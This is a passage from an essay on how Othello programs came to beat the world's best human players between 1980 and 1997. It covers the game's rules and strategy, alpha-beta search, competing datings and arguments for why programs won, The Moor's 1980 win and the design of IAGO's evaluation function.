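# How computer programs overtook the best human Othello players, 1980 to 1997

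## The rules of Othello and how a program chooses a move

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and a player captures the opponent's discs by enclosing them in a straight line and turning them over. The game involves no chance or hidden information, which made it, like chess and checkers, a natural test for game-playing programs. In 1980 a program called The Moor won a single game against the reigning world champion, Hiroshi Inoue. In August 1997 another program, Logistello, beat the reigning champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of a match. People still disagree about exactly when in those seventeen years programs became stronger than the best human players, and why.

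### Where the game came from

Othello descends from reversi, a Victorian parlour game. Two Englishmen, Lewis Waterman and John Mollett, each claimed to have invented reversi in 1883 and called the other a fraud, according to the British Othello Federation's *British Origins*. The old rules made play different from modern Othello. In reversi, according to Seeley (2020) in *"Reversi" versus Othello*, the players themselves placed the first four discs in the centre, and the game ended as soon as either side had no move.

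Goro Hasegawa created the modern version in Japan. According to his obituary in The Japan Times (2016), he improvised the game with go stones as a schoolboy in Mito and years later took the idea to the toy maker Tsukuda, which released it in 1973 under a name borrowed from Shakespeare's play. World championships began in 1977. How much Hasegawa owed to reversi is uncertain. According to the World Othello Federation's *Othello History*, reversi was played in Japan by 1907 under the name Genpei Go. Murakami, the champion who lost to Logistello, also mentions genpei-go in his magazine article *Othello* (2000). Seeley is therefore probably wrong in thinking that nobody had played reversi in Japan, but this does not show that Hasegawa had seen the older game.

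### Rules, notation and scoring

Letters a to h label the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 label the rows from top to bottom, so a1 is the top left corner and h8 the bottom right. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first.

A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The line may run along a row, a column or a diagonal. The player must then turn over every disc enclosed this way, in all directions.

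Suppose Black opens at f5. The white disc on e5 now lies between f5 and the black disc on d5, so it turns black. (Black's other possible first moves, c4, d3 and e6, are equivalent by symmetry.) White can answer at f6, which encloses e5 on the diagonal between f6 and d4 and turns it white again. Although e5 also lies between black discs on d5 and f5, it stays white because only the disc just played can capture. Black can then play c4, d3, e6 or f7. If Black chooses e6, e5 turns black again, and White can reply at f4, flipping e4 along the row and f5 down the column.

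A player who has a legal move must make one, even if it is harmful. If no move would flip a disc, the player must pass and the opponent moves again. The game ends when neither side can move, normally when the board is full after 60 moves. Rosenbloom (1981), in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, counted seven early finishes in 77 recorded games from a tournament between programs.

The player with more discs at the end wins, and 32–32 is a draw. According to Rose's strategy book *Othello* (2005), the World Championship adds any empty squares to the winner's score, so a game that ends 32–29 is recorded as 35–29.

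Chess players often count one turn by each side as a single move. To avoid confusion, programmers call one turn by one player a ply. A six-ply search looks ahead three turns for each side.

### Corners, mobility and parity

Beginners usually try to flip as many discs as possible on every turn. This strategy loses badly to anyone who knows the game, because discs keep changing colour and only the final count matters. Good players consider a few other things, which every serious program has also had to take into account in some form.

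The corners matter most because a disc there can never be flipped. To flip a disc, the opponent needs a disc on each side of it along some line, and every line through a corner ends there. The squares diagonally next to the corners (b2, g2, b7 and g7), which players call X-squares, are dangerous because a disc there can give the opponent the corner. In one of Rose's examples, White plays early at g7. Black cannot take h8 at once because no black disc lies further along the diagonal to complete the line. So Black plays b5, which flips the white disc on e5. White cannot flip e5 back, and Black takes the corner on the next turn.

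A corner disc also protects discs of the same colour next to it on the edge. Suppose Black holds h8 and has a disc beside it on g8. Three of the four lines through g8 run off the board on one side, so White could capture the disc only along the bottom edge, where the permanent black disc on h8 blocks one end. The disc on g8 is therefore stable, meaning that it can never be flipped. It protects a black disc on f8 in the same way, and so on along the edge. An early corner is worth more than a late one because it leaves more time to add stable discs.

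A competent player does not give up a corner by choice, so the way to get one is to leave the opponent with no safe move. Mobility, the number of moves a player has now or potentially, is therefore the main concern in the middle of the game. Rose gives a position in which White has nine legal moves and picks g3 because it flips the most discs, turning a whole line of black discs white. After Black's quiet reply at f7, White has only two legal moves, both of which give up a corner, while Black's options have grown from seven moves to seventeen. A disc that borders an empty square gives the opponent something to flip, so White's long wall of such discs gave Black many more moves and left White with few.

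An extra turn helps a player in most games, but it can hurt in Othello. Rose ran the program WZebra on a common opening position, and it put White 1.73 discs ahead after White's best move. Rose then gave White an extra turn, and WZebra put White 8.84 discs behind.

Near the end of the game, parity becomes the main concern. Parity is the advantage of making the last move, either in the whole game or in one empty region of the board. The last move is valuable because nobody can flip back the discs it captures. Rose's smallest example has two empty squares, g1 and the corner h1. If Black takes the corner and White fills g1, Black finishes with 37 discs. If White has to start and takes the corner, Black fills g1 and finishes with 38, so Black does better by letting White have the corner. Parity can also decide who wins. In another of Rose's positions, with four empty squares, Black loses 31–33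 when moving first but wins 37–27 when White has to move first.

Since 60 squares are empty at the start, White makes the last move of any game without passes. Black can counter this by leaving an empty region where White has no legal move. At the 1982 World Championship, Tanida, playing Black, had four empty squares left: three in the top left corner and one at e1, where White had no legal move. Tanida played b1, and White had to reply at a1. Tanida then filled b2, White passed, and Tanida took e1 to win 33–31.

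### Minimax and alpha-beta search

A program chooses its move by looking ahead. It generates every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each of those, and so on, producing a tree of possible continuations. It then assigns a number to each position at the tips of the tree, called leaves. The number could be Black's lead in discs, for example, which Black tries to maximize and White tries to minimize.

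Minimax is the rule for choosing a move from those numbers. It assumes that each side will make the move that is best for itself. A position is therefore worth the lowest of the numbers below it in the tree when White is to move, and the highest when Black is to move. Here is a tree of two plies, in which Black has three moves and White has three replies to each.

| Black's move | Black's lead after each white reply | Value of the move |
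|---|---|---|
| A | +6, +2, +8 | +2 |
| B | −4, +10, +12 | −4 |
| C | +4, +8, +6 | +4 |

Move B could lead to the highest score in the table, but White would instead choose the reply that scores −4. Black's best move is C, which guarantees a lead of 4.

Plain minimax examines all nine leaves, but alpha-beta search gets the same answer from fewer. Suppose the program works through the table from top to bottom. It first finds that A guarantees Black +2. The first reply to B gives −4, so White can hold Black to −4 or less, and B cannot be better than A whatever the other two replies are worth. The program skips those replies and goes on to C. It examines seven leaves in all and still chooses C.

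The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with C and always looked at White's strongest reply first, it would have needed only one leaf to reject A and another to reject B, for a total of five. The saving is small on a tree this size but grows rapidly with depth. A tree with ten moves at every position has a million leaves at six plies. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta search needs to examine 10³ + 10³ − 1 of them, or 1,999.

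A search's branching factor is the average number of moves it must follow from each position. Rosenbloom, who wrote the program IAGO, measured a branching factor of 9.9 for Othello without pruning. IAGO had 30 minutes for all its moves in a game, enough to examine about 10,000 leaves per move. Plain minimax would have reached a depth of 4.0 plies within that limit. IAGO averaged 6.3 plies by using alpha-beta search and trying to search promising moves first. That depth corresponds to a branching factor of roughly 4.3, compared with a theoretical minimum that Rosenbloom put at 3.7. So by 1981 a good program already had most of the benefit that alpha-beta search could provide, and searching much deeper required a faster machine or some way of skipping moves that alpha-beta search would have examined.

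### Estimating a position, and counting it

A six-ply search from the middle of a game stops before the game ends, so the program has to estimate the value of the positions at the leaves of the tree. It does this with an evaluation function, a formula that takes a position and returns a number estimating who will win, or by how much. A crude one for Othello might award points for corners, subtract some for discs on X-squares beside an empty corner, and add the difference between the two sides' numbers of legal moves. Counting only discs would mislead the program for most of the game, for the reasons that Rose's examples show.

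Minimax uses these estimates as if they were exact. If the evaluation function overrates a position, the search will favour moves that lead to it, and alpha-beta search only reaches the same choice sooner. Searching deeper helps in part because the program then evaluates positions closer to the end of the game, when less of the outcome is left to estimate.

When the search reaches the end of the game, the program no longer needs an evaluation function. It counts the discs at each leaf, and minimax passes these exact results up the tree to find the best move available. Programmers call this solving the endgame. This is practical in Othello because every move fills a square, so the number of possible continuations shrinks as the game goes on. With ten squares empty, the players can fill them in at most 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 orders, about 3.6 million, and the real number is much smaller because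 many of those orders include illegal moves. With twenty empty, the ceiling is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Each extra empty square adds more work than the last, so how early a program could start solving depended heavily on its speed.

Takizawa (2023) estimates in *Othello is Solved* that the whole game has about 10²⁸ possible positions and 10⁵⁸ possible games. Takizawa still proved, using a supercomputer and a modified version of the program Edax, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Such a proof was out of reach between 1980 and 1997, when programs relied on estimates in the opening and middle of the game and played perfectly only near the end.

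### The main dates, and the human range

- 1980: The Moor wins one game against Hiroshi Inoue at a tournament for people and programs.
- 1981: IAGO wins a tournament for programs 8–0, and the world champion, Jonathan Cerf, calls the top programs "equal (if not superior) to the best human players", as Rosenbloom reports.
- 1986 to 1990: Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan publish their work on BILL, in papers that the Chess Programming Wiki's *Othello* dates to 1986, 1988 and 1990.
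- 1993: Hans Berliner, an artificial intelligence researcher, writes that human players are refusing all computer challenges, and Michael Buro develops Logistello; Murakami records both.
- 1997: Logistello beats Murakami 6–0 in Princeton, New Jersey, from 4 to 7 August.

Most of these events concern the very top of the game, and a program can be far better than nearly everyone who plays Othello and still lose to the champion. The human range is the span of skill from an ordinary player to the world champion, and a program exceeds it only when it plays better than the champion. The official American ratings of the time give some idea of the gaps in skill between players. According to Rosenbloom, ten rating points stood for one disc of expected margin and the classes of player were 200 points apart, so a player one class above an opponent was expected to win by about 42 discs to 22.

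## When programs overtook the champions, and why: the competing views

Informed estimates of when Othello programs overtook the world champion range from 1980 to August 1997. Champions seldom played programs in those years, so people had to infer the date from games between programs, ratings, or a handful of games against people.

### Dates from 1980 to 1997

Jonathan Cerf, an American, became world champion in 1980, the same year he lost a game to a program in a tournament for people and machines. In January 1981, IAGO won a tournament of twenty programs in Santa Cruz. Cerf wrote in a review of that tournament that the top programs were "equal (if not superior)" to the best people. As the reigning champion, he had little reason to overstate the programs' strength, and he had played one himself.

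In the doctoral thesis *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) gives a slightly earlier date. Allis writes that Othello programs "have played at the level of the human world champion since 1980", citing The Moor's win over Hiroshi Inoue that year. Yet Allis opens the thesis with a warning against this kind of inference. Arthur Samuel's checkers program once won a game against a master, and many people wrongly concluded that it played at master level. Allis gives no reason to treat The Moor's single win differently.

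Cerf had more games to judge from, but no people played at Santa Cruz, so he had to compare the programs' moves with what he thought strong players would have done. If he was right, a 1981 program given positions from the champions' games should choose moves about as good as theirs. Matthew Ginsberg, who organised an event for leading game programs in 1997, took the opposite view. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) quotes him as saying that ten years earlier "no computers were close to the championship level in any of these games". Ginsberg was speaking of seven games, including Othello, and offered no evidence specific to Othello, so his remark carries less weight than Cerf's.

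Other writers think programs overtook the champions between IAGO and Logistello, when programs kept improving and no champion played them. Souris, in an entry for a puzzle newsgroup's archive, wrote that by 1992 the best programs "may have reached or surpassed" the best people. Souris also noted that BILL had beaten Brian Rose, the highest-rated American. By 1994 Allis was more definite, writing that on the rating lists several programs "clearly exceed the strongest human players in playing strength". Ratings are better evidence than one game if the programs and people on the list have played each other often enough, but Allis does not name the lists or say whom the programs had played. If this dating is right, programs from the late 1980s should beat IAGO easily and win most of their few games against leading players.

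In 1993, Hans Berliner attributed the lack of matches to human players sensing defeat. Murakami read this with "pure anger" and wrote to Berliner that he would accept a challenge from any player, "living or otherwise". Berliner tried to arrange a match, but his wife fell ill and he could not find a sponsor. The lack of matches is therefore poor evidence that the champions knew they were beaten. However, some Japanese players later urged Murakami not to play Logistello because they feared a defeat would make Othello look as simple as its rules.

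In *Othello man machine match*, a newsgroup discussion, Althoefer (1997) reported that several strong players had claimed until 3 August 1997, the day before the match began, that people were stronger than programs if the conditions were fair and money was at stake. This was a reasonable position, since people, unlike machines, may play carelessly in quick games for nothing. The match met both conditions, with two hours per player for each game and, according to the organisers' *Frequently asked questions about the match*, a prize of $4,000. The organisers also treated the question as open, writing that the result "will tell" whether the strongest programs were better than people.

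After studying Logistello's earlier games, Murakami thought he had a "very slim chance" of winning the match and hoped to take one game, though if the doubters were right he should at least have been competitive. Others in the newsgroup said afterwards that the 6–0 result had not surprised them. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer, pointed out that Othello programs had been good for some time, and that his own students worked from a paper called something like "how to write a world championship othello program". Jay Scott, who ran a website on machine learning in games, compared the gap between the top programs and the best people to the gap between Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, and a player rated 2000. Kasparov's rating was about 2800, and a lead of 800 points implies an expected score of about 99 per cent. Althoefer agreed, though both were writing after the match.

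A one-sided match could prove the doubters wrong without showing when programs had overtaken the champions, because a program that had been ahead for ten years would also have won.

### Whether Othello fell early

Measured by matches won, Othello programs overtook the human champions later than chess and checkers programs did. Buro (2000) notes in *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* that Logistello's match came three months after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. According to Peterson, the checkers program Chinook became champion in effect in 1994, when illness forced Marion Tinsley to resign their match after six draws.

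Estimates of strength put the games in a different order from the match dates. In 1990 Allis and colleagues predicted that by 2000 programs would be significantly stronger than the world champion at five games: checkers, renju, Scrabble, backgammon and Othello. In 1994 Allis wrote that only Othello was known to have reached that level. The best chess program of the time, Deep Thought, ranked between 100th and 150th in the world. Buro writes that many people still regarded Kasparov as the better player after Deep Blue's win, and Murakami thinks that Kasparov would have won under better conditions. So the chess match may have come a little before the machines were stronger, while the Othello match probably came years after. If Berliner had found a sponsor in 1993, and his program had won, Othello would have been ahead of checkers and chess in match date as well as strength.

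Later summaries are not much help with the date. *Game playing* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, gives years for checkers and chess but not for Othello. It says only that human champions refuse to play computers, "who are too good", although Murakami had played one in 1997.

The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long programs took to cross the human range in several games, starting from beginner level. Its estimates are about 49 years for chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), about 38 years, and at least 33, for checkers (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020), and more than 30 years for Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*). The group's index, *Range of human performance*, lists no estimate for Othello. Another project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*,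 does not cover Othello either, but it notes that when programmers test their programs only against experts, nobody can say when the programs passed beginners and average players. The same problem applies to Othello, where one of the few clues is a remark in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* that IAGO routinely beat everyone in its home computer science department, including its programmer.

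Counting from Othello's release in 1973, and leaving aside any earlier program for reversi, the crossing took at most roughly 24 years, even if programs did not pass the champions until 1997. That is shorter than any of AI Impacts' figures for the other three games. But a quick crossing is not necessarily an early one, and Othello programmers started late, which helped them. Chess programming began around 1950, before anyone had worked out alpha-beta search or built a machine fast enough to make good use of it. Someone writing an Othello program in the late 1970s could take alpha-beta search from chess and run it on a far better computer.

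### Explanations for the programs' success

Most explanations of the programs' success include more than one reason. Scott's newsgroup post gives three: programs solve the endgame surprisingly early, machine learning has made their evaluation functions accurate, and people find it hard to picture the board several moves ahead. Others would add faster computers or the short history of the human game. These reasons are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about the evidence.

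**The game suits computers.** According to the organisers' page, Othello is simpler than chess "at least for computers", because a player has about 10 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and games are shorter. Logistello examined about 160,000 positions a second on an ordinary PC and Deep Blue more than 200 million, yet both looked about 13 plies ahead. If this explains the result, programs should have reached championship strength on cheap machines, and their advantage should have been greatest near the end of the game, where they could search every line.

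Size alone does not explain the order in which programs overtook the human champions, however. Allis estimates that solving checkers would require searching a tree with about 10³¹ leaves, compared with 10⁵⁸ for Othello and 10¹²³ for chess. If size determined the order, programs would have overtaken the checkers champion first. But in 1994 Allis judged that programs had already passed the champion in Othello and had not done so in checkers.

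**Othello is hard for people.** This could explain why programs overtook people at Othello before checkers. Murakami points out that one Othello move can flip up to 18 discs, in up to eight directions, whereas a move in chess or Go normally makes a single change to the board. During the match he was checking several lines 10 to 15 plies ahead, which he considers about the limit for a person. Checkers players can make up for limited look-ahead with knowledge. According to Allis, Tinsley knew the value of many positions that a program could work out only by searching 50 plies or more. Allis found no knowledge or skill in Othello that people had and programs lacked.

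If human weakness was the main cause, exact searches of old championship games should show that the best players often made mistakes, especially late in the game. More practice should not have been enough for them to win either, and Murakami believed that he would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger. But he also says that people had great trouble getting even an equal position out of the opening against Logistello. That part of its advantage had little to do with the endgame, which suggests that the way Buro built the program also mattered.

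**Better methods made the difference.** Buro argues for learning from data. He used machine learning to tune every part of Logistello that helped to choose a move, and he calls the program the "second breakthrough of machine learning applied to games", after the backgammon program TD-Gammon. In his tests, a better way of fitting the evaluation function helped about as much as searching two plies deeper or using a computer ten times as fast. Scott writes more generally, on the web page *the strong learning othello programs*, that learning programs "have outstripped handmade programs".

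Two days before the match began, Peterson called backgammon "the one major success for automated learning in the domain of games" and added that neural networks had generally worked less well for games without chance, such as Othello. Buro fitted Logistello's weights by linear regression, a much older statistical method, instead of using a neural network, so Peterson's point about networks does not apply to Logistello.

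If learning was decisive, a program with a learned evaluation function should beat a hand-tuned one on the same computer, even when the hand-tuned program searches deeper. If learning was necessary to match the champions, then Cerf was wrong that the hand-tuned IAGO was as good as they were in 1981.

**Faster computers made the difference.** Buro's paper opens by quoting Berliner, who thought the most important trend in fifty years of artificial intelligence was that computers "got considerably faster". Monty Newborn, a computer chess researcher whom Peterson interviewed, said that experiments in chess had clearly shown programs playing better on faster machines. In Othello, IAGO examined 10,000 leaves per move, or about 170 a second. Logistello examined 160,000 positions a second, nearly a thousand times as many, although some of the gain may have come from more efficient code. At Buro's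 rate of two plies for each tenfold increase in speed, a thousandfold increase would add about six plies.

Rosenbloom thought computing power was not the main cause of success in computer Othello. The programs that finished second to seventh at Santa Cruz all ran on microcomputers, while IAGO had a much larger machine. This is a fair point about the differences between programs in 1981, but it is little evidence of what sixteen years of faster hardware did for all of them. A more direct test would be to run an old program on a 1997 computer. If speed was what mattered, the program should play at about the champion's level.

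**The human game was young.** When Cerf gave his verdict, Othello had been on sale for less than eight years and the world championship had existed for four. Rosenbloom knew of only one book about the game in English, written in part by Hasegawa, and found its advice more misleading than helpful. When he began work on IAGO, he had played about ten games, all against a very poor program. After about five months of work, IAGO reached the level that Cerf praised. Such fast progress would be remarkable in a game with centuries of theory, but it is less so if the best Othello players were still working out how to play.

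If the human game was immature, champions should have improved considerably between 1981 and 1997. A program equal to the best players of 1981 might then have lost to those of 1990, and Cerf could have been right about his own time without settling the question for later champions. The argument is weaker where it relies on the number of players, because Murakami says that the All Japan Championship, which began in 1973, drew several thousand entrants a year. The leading Japanese players had therefore already faced a lot of competition by 1981.

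## The Moor's win over Hiroshi Inoue in 1980

The Moor beat Inoue less than three years after hobby magazines began printing Othello programs for readers to type into their computers. Most of the early programs played badly, but the better ones had improved a lot by 1980.

### Programs before 1980

In October 1977 BYTE, a magazine for computer hobbyists, printed a short Othello program by Duda, written in BASIC. *Othello, a New Ancient Game* (Duda, 1977) presented it as a way to learn the game and "an entertaining addition to your games library". Within weeks, Creative Computing printed a program by Ed Wright, which searched ahead.

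Peter Frey, a psychologist at Northwestern University, tested some of these programs and described the results in BYTE's *Computers and Education* (1980). Frey wanted to write a program that chose moves the way people do, so a student, Steven Grady, recruited five people who had never played and asked them to explain their thinking as they learned. All five began by flipping as many discs as possible. After a game or two they saw that corners and edges mattered more, and soon afterwards that playing next to a corner was dangerous. One had worked out most of this by the third game, while another needed eight games.

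Frey turned these ideas into a list that ranked the 60 squares. The corners came first, followed by the edge squares two away from a corner, and the X-squares came last. A program went down the list and played the first legal move it found, without looking ahead. It won 57 to 7 against a commercial program by Tim Quinlan that always chose the move that flipped the most discs. According to Frey, the program would also regularly beat "experienced children, beginning adults, and many commercial computer Othello programs", but it was no match for a serious player.

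By the middle of 1980 a home computer could beat a beginner without any search, and many of the programs on sale still played worse than that. This is better evidence about the weakest human players than Rosenbloom's remark that IAGO beat everyone in his department, because Frey had watched beginners learn and knew roughly how many games of experience his list represented.

A program could search ahead and still play badly if it misjudged the positions it reached. Wright's program, for example, would play on an edge square next to a corner. Suppose it plays b1 when the rest of the top edge is empty, and the opponent answers at f1. If the program continues with c1, the opponent plays d1 and threatens to take the corner at a1, because the discs on b1 and c1 now lie between a1 and d1. The program can capture d1 by playing e1, but then its row from b1 to e1 lies between a1 and f1, and the opponent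 takes the corner anyway. Frey found that the other replies also lose the corner. His own full program, which stored values for several hundred edge patterns, regularly beat Wright's, although it ran on a TRS-80 home computer and Wright's ran on a Control Data 6600, a large scientific machine.

Another common method was to give every square a fixed value, add up the values of the squares each side held, and prefer positions with a better total. Rosenbloom cites Peter Maggs's 1979 article in BYTE as describing a typical program of this kind. Such a program avoids the worst beginner's mistakes but ignores mobility. Frey already understood that mobility mattered and advised programmers to prefer moves that flipped few discs and kept the program's discs in the middle of the board.

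### The tournament at Northwestern

According to *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, the eight invited entrants in the Northwestern tournament were Inoue, the American champion Jonathan Cerf and six programs, one of them an early version of IAGO. Frey later published a description of the event and the final standings.

The Moor probably beat Inoue on 19 June 1980. Rosenbloom dates the tournament to June 1980, but Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, dates the win to 19 June 1981. David Levy ran the London company that produced The Moor, but he was writing three or four years later and probably got the year wrong. He calls Inoue the reigning world champion, which Inoue no longer was in June 1981. Inoue won his second world title in 1979, beating Cerf in the final (World Othello Federation, *Interview with Jonathan Cerf*, 2025), and Cerf took the title in London on 27 October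 1980 (World Othello Federation, *World Othello Championship 1980*). Rosenbloom also places the Northwestern event before the Santa Cruz tournament of January 1981, for which he improved IAGO.

IAGO came fifth. It played each of the other seven entrants once, losing to both humans, Inoue and Cerf, and getting three wins, a loss and a draw against the other five programs. If every entrant played a full schedule, Inoue and Cerf each played six games against programs. Some later accounts describe The Moor's win as one game of a six-game match against Inoue, but those six games were probably his games against six different programs.

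Rosenbloom noted that both people "lost to a program in this tournament". In the 2025 interview, Cerf remembered losing a public game to a computer, probably at this tournament. He said he immediately regretted agreeing to play because he felt he was letting other human players down.

Rosenbloom notes that the two programs that did best both ran on microcomputers. IAGO ran on a larger machine but still relied on fixed values for squares. Its respectable score against the other programs suggests that most of them were not much more advanced.

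### Who wrote The Moor, and how it played

Rosenbloom credits The Moor to Levy and Kevin O'Connell, while some later histories credit Mike Reeve and Levy. In his own article, Levy does not name a programmer and says only that The Moor was "written in my company in London". The table of results from Santa Cruz in BYTE (1981) credits the entry from Philidor Software, London, to Levy and O'Connell. These accounts could all be true if Reeve wrote some or all of the code and Levy and O'Connell entered it under their own names, as the heads of a software company might. Rosenbloom and BYTE, both from 1981, are more reliable evidence of who entered the program than of who wrote it.

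At Santa Cruz, The Moor, an assembly-language program, ran on a 2 MHz 6502 processor, the kind of chip found in the Apple II and other home computers. Assembly language gives a programmer direct control over the machine. Each instruction on a 6502 takes at least two clock cycles, so at 2 MHz it could carry out at most a million instructions a second. If The Moor used similar hardware at Northwestern, Inoue lost to a machine that an ordinary household could have bought, which fits the view that Othello suits computers.

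Levy did not explain how The Moor chose its moves. Rosenbloom found that most of the programmers who competed in these tournaments were reluctant to publish their methods, because they wanted to keep a competitive edge and, in many cases, had a product to sell. The best clue to The Moor's method is its game against IAGO at Santa Cruz, where it led by 32 discs to 2 after 30 moves but lost 51–13. Rosenbloom thought The Moor's play was greedy enough to show why flipping as many discs as possible fails, although the program was probably not simply doing that.

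A strong player should have been able to exploit this weakness, so Inoue's loss to The Moor is surprising. An exact search of the last 20 or so moves could show whether The Moor outplayed Inoue or Inoue lost a won position, but Levy gives neither the moves nor the score. One possible explanation is that Inoue experimented early in the game. In the World Othello Federation interview, Cerf recalled reaching a good position against him in the first game of the 1979 final. Cerf's best guess was that Inoue enjoyed trying experimental moves early on, even in important games, and trusted himself to recover. If Inoue did the same at Northwestern, he may have given The Moor an advantage that he would not have given a leading Japanese player. Cerf was guessing about the 1979 game, though, and he said nothing about Inoue's play against programs.

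### How much one win proves

Allis dates championship-level play in Othello from this game, but a program was likely to win at least one game against a person at Northwestern even if the people were much stronger. Two people and six programs all played each other, which made 12 games between a person and a program. If the person had a 90 per cent chance of winning each one, independently of the others, and there were no draws, the chance of at least one win for a program would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent.

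The table shows how the chances change with the strength of the people, ignoring draws.

| Person's chance of winning each game | At least one program wins in 12 games | Inoue loses at least one of his six | Inoue and Cerf both lose at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 26% | 7% |
| 90% | 72% | 47% | 22% |
| 80% | 93% | 74% | 54% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 98% | 97% |

The third column is the most relevant to Allis's claim, since he relies on the defeat of the world champion. A champion who beat these programs nine times out of ten would still lose to one of them in almost half of such tournaments. People would remember the program that beat the champion, as they remember The Moor.

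That both people lost at least one game is stronger evidence. If they had a 95 per cent chance of winning each game, this would happen in only 7 per cent of tournaments, so the programs were probably stronger than that. But it does not show that the programs were as good as the people. If Inoue and Cerf lost one game each and won the rest, they won 10 games out of 12, or 83 per cent. If the two sides were evenly matched, each person would lose exactly one game less than 1 per cent of the time. However, Rosenbloom does not say how many games each person lost, and if they lost two or three each, the programs were much closer to them in strength.

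These figures also treat the six programs as equally good and the two people as equally good, which they were not. Cerf said in the interview that in 1979 he had been "by no means the second best player in the world", and that he thought the best 500 were all Japanese. His loss is therefore weaker evidence than Inoue's of how the programs compared with the best human players. If The Moor was much the strongest program, its chance against Inoue could have been well above the programs' average.

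The Moor's later results give little reason to think it was as good as the world champion. Seven months after Northwestern, it won four games and lost four at Santa Cruz, finishing 12th out of 20. Frey warned in BYTE that the win-loss records there were an imperfect guide to strength, because the organisers paired programs with others that were doing about equally well. Even so, if The Moor had been as good as the world champion in June, about half the field would have been at least that good by January. Cerf came close to that judgement of the Santa Cruz field, but only for the top programs, and The Moor was not one of them.

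A match in 1983 also suggests that microcomputer programs had not yet reached the top. Cerf, who had retired from tournaments in 1981, beat Odin, a commercial program by Frey and Larry Atkin, in two straight games. According to the World Othello Federation interviewer, both were wipe-outs, in which the program finished with no discs. Two games are a small sample, and Odin was a different program from The Moor, but Frey and Atkin's joint entry had finished well above The Moor at Santa Cruz.

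Levy claims something different from Allis. He writes that this was the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a program "in a game of pure skill". That wording excludes backgammon, in which a program by Hans Berliner had beaten the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in Monte Carlo in July 1979, though Berliner admitted that the program also had the better dice. Levy's claim about who won first is plausible, and it would be true even if The Moor had won by luck. He did not say that programs had become stronger than the champions. He wrote that by 1984 they had been winning games against the strongest people "from time to time", which weaker opponents would also be expected to do.

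Levy's examples from chess show that a program can beat a leading player and still be much weaker than the best players. A chess program had beaten Robert Hübner, then one of the ten best players in the world, at blitz, in which both sides must move very quickly. Yet Levy thought the best chess programs of 1984 were still not near world championship standard. The Moor's win is better evidence of a program's strength because it came in a tournament game, but it was only one game.

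Levy also writes that The Moor later beat the British champion of 1981, "Neil Cosel", by 61 to 2, and compares this to winning Bobby Fischer's queen at chess. He probably means Neil Cogle, who played for England at the 1980 world championship and lost there by only 33–31 to Cerf, who became world champion. If so, the result is more impressive than a win over an unknown amateur. However, Levy was describing his own company's program, seems to have got the opponent's name wrong, and does not say whether the two played other games.

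The margin also means less than it would in chess. Even the best Othello players can lose nearly every disc late in the game if they run out of safe moves. At the world championship in October 1981, Hidenori Maruoka of Japan lost a game to Brian Rose by 64–0 and still won the title, according to the World Othello Federation's *World Othello Championship 1981*.

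## IAGO: a hand-built program called world-championship level

Paul Rosenbloom wrote IAGO as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. In the seven months between the Northwestern and Santa Cruz tournaments, he replaced its method of evaluating positions, choosing the features and their weights himself. His report, *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, explains how IAGO picked its moves. The new version had not played anyone of championship standard, so the claim in the title is hard to check.

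### Why three simple strategies fail

The Moor came close to following the most obvious strategy, taking as many discs as possible on every move, when it played IAGO at Santa Cruz. When The Moor led by 32 discs to 2, it had few moves available because IAGO had hardly any discs to flip, and IAGO could recapture nearly all of The Moor's discs. IAGO kept The Moor short of moves from then on, leaving it only bad ones when possible, and won easily.

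Adding up fixed values for squares, as IAGO did at Northwestern, fails for a similar reason, because the sum does not reflect whether a program is about to run out of moves. Near the end of its game with Inoue, IAGO had no legal move, and Inoue played c8, h8, g7, a7, a1 and a2 in a row, taking two corners. Inoue won 43–21.

A few discs in the wrong places can leave a player as short of good moves as a long wall of discs can. Rosenbloom had never tested the strategy of keeping as few discs as possible, but he reprints a position in which it fails. Black has only 7 discs to White's 39, yet has just two legal moves, both of which give White a corner.

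Each of these strategies measures something that only loosely follows what matters. Rosenbloom therefore had IAGO measure stability and mobility directly.

### How IAGO valued a position

IAGO's evaluation function had four parts. Rosenbloom scaled each to run from −1,000 to 1,000, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results:

Value = E × edge stability + 36 × internal stability + C × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility

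Two of the weights depended on the move number, m:

- E = 312 + 6.24m
- C = 50 + 2m up to move 25, and 75 + m after that

At move 30, for example, E is about 499 and C is 105. Rosenbloom started from opinions about how much each part mattered, played a few variations against each other and kept the best.

The edge weight was always at least three times as large as any other weight, so IAGO played for mobility until it found a way to win edges.

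#### The edge table

An edge has eight squares, including its two corners, and each can be black, white or empty. That makes 3⁸, or 6,561, possible arrangements. IAGO stored a value for each, so during a game it could look up an edge instead of analysing it.

The edge values had to account for whose turn it was. Just before his six moves in a row, Inoue could play c8 and then h8 to secure seven squares of the bottom edge. If it had been IAGO's turn, the program could have played c8 and secured seven squares for itself. The table listed each edge from Black's point of view with Black to move, and IAGO worked out the other cases by swapping colours and signs.

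To compute the table, the program first gave every edge a starting value by adding up these scores for its discs, positive for black and negative for white:

| Position of the disc | Stable | Safe for one move | Open to capture next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 700 | – | – |
| Next to a corner | 1,200 | 200 | −25 |
| Two squares from a corner | 1,000 | 200 | 75 |
| Middle of the edge | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

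(A corner disc scores less than other stable discs, but it counts on two edges.)

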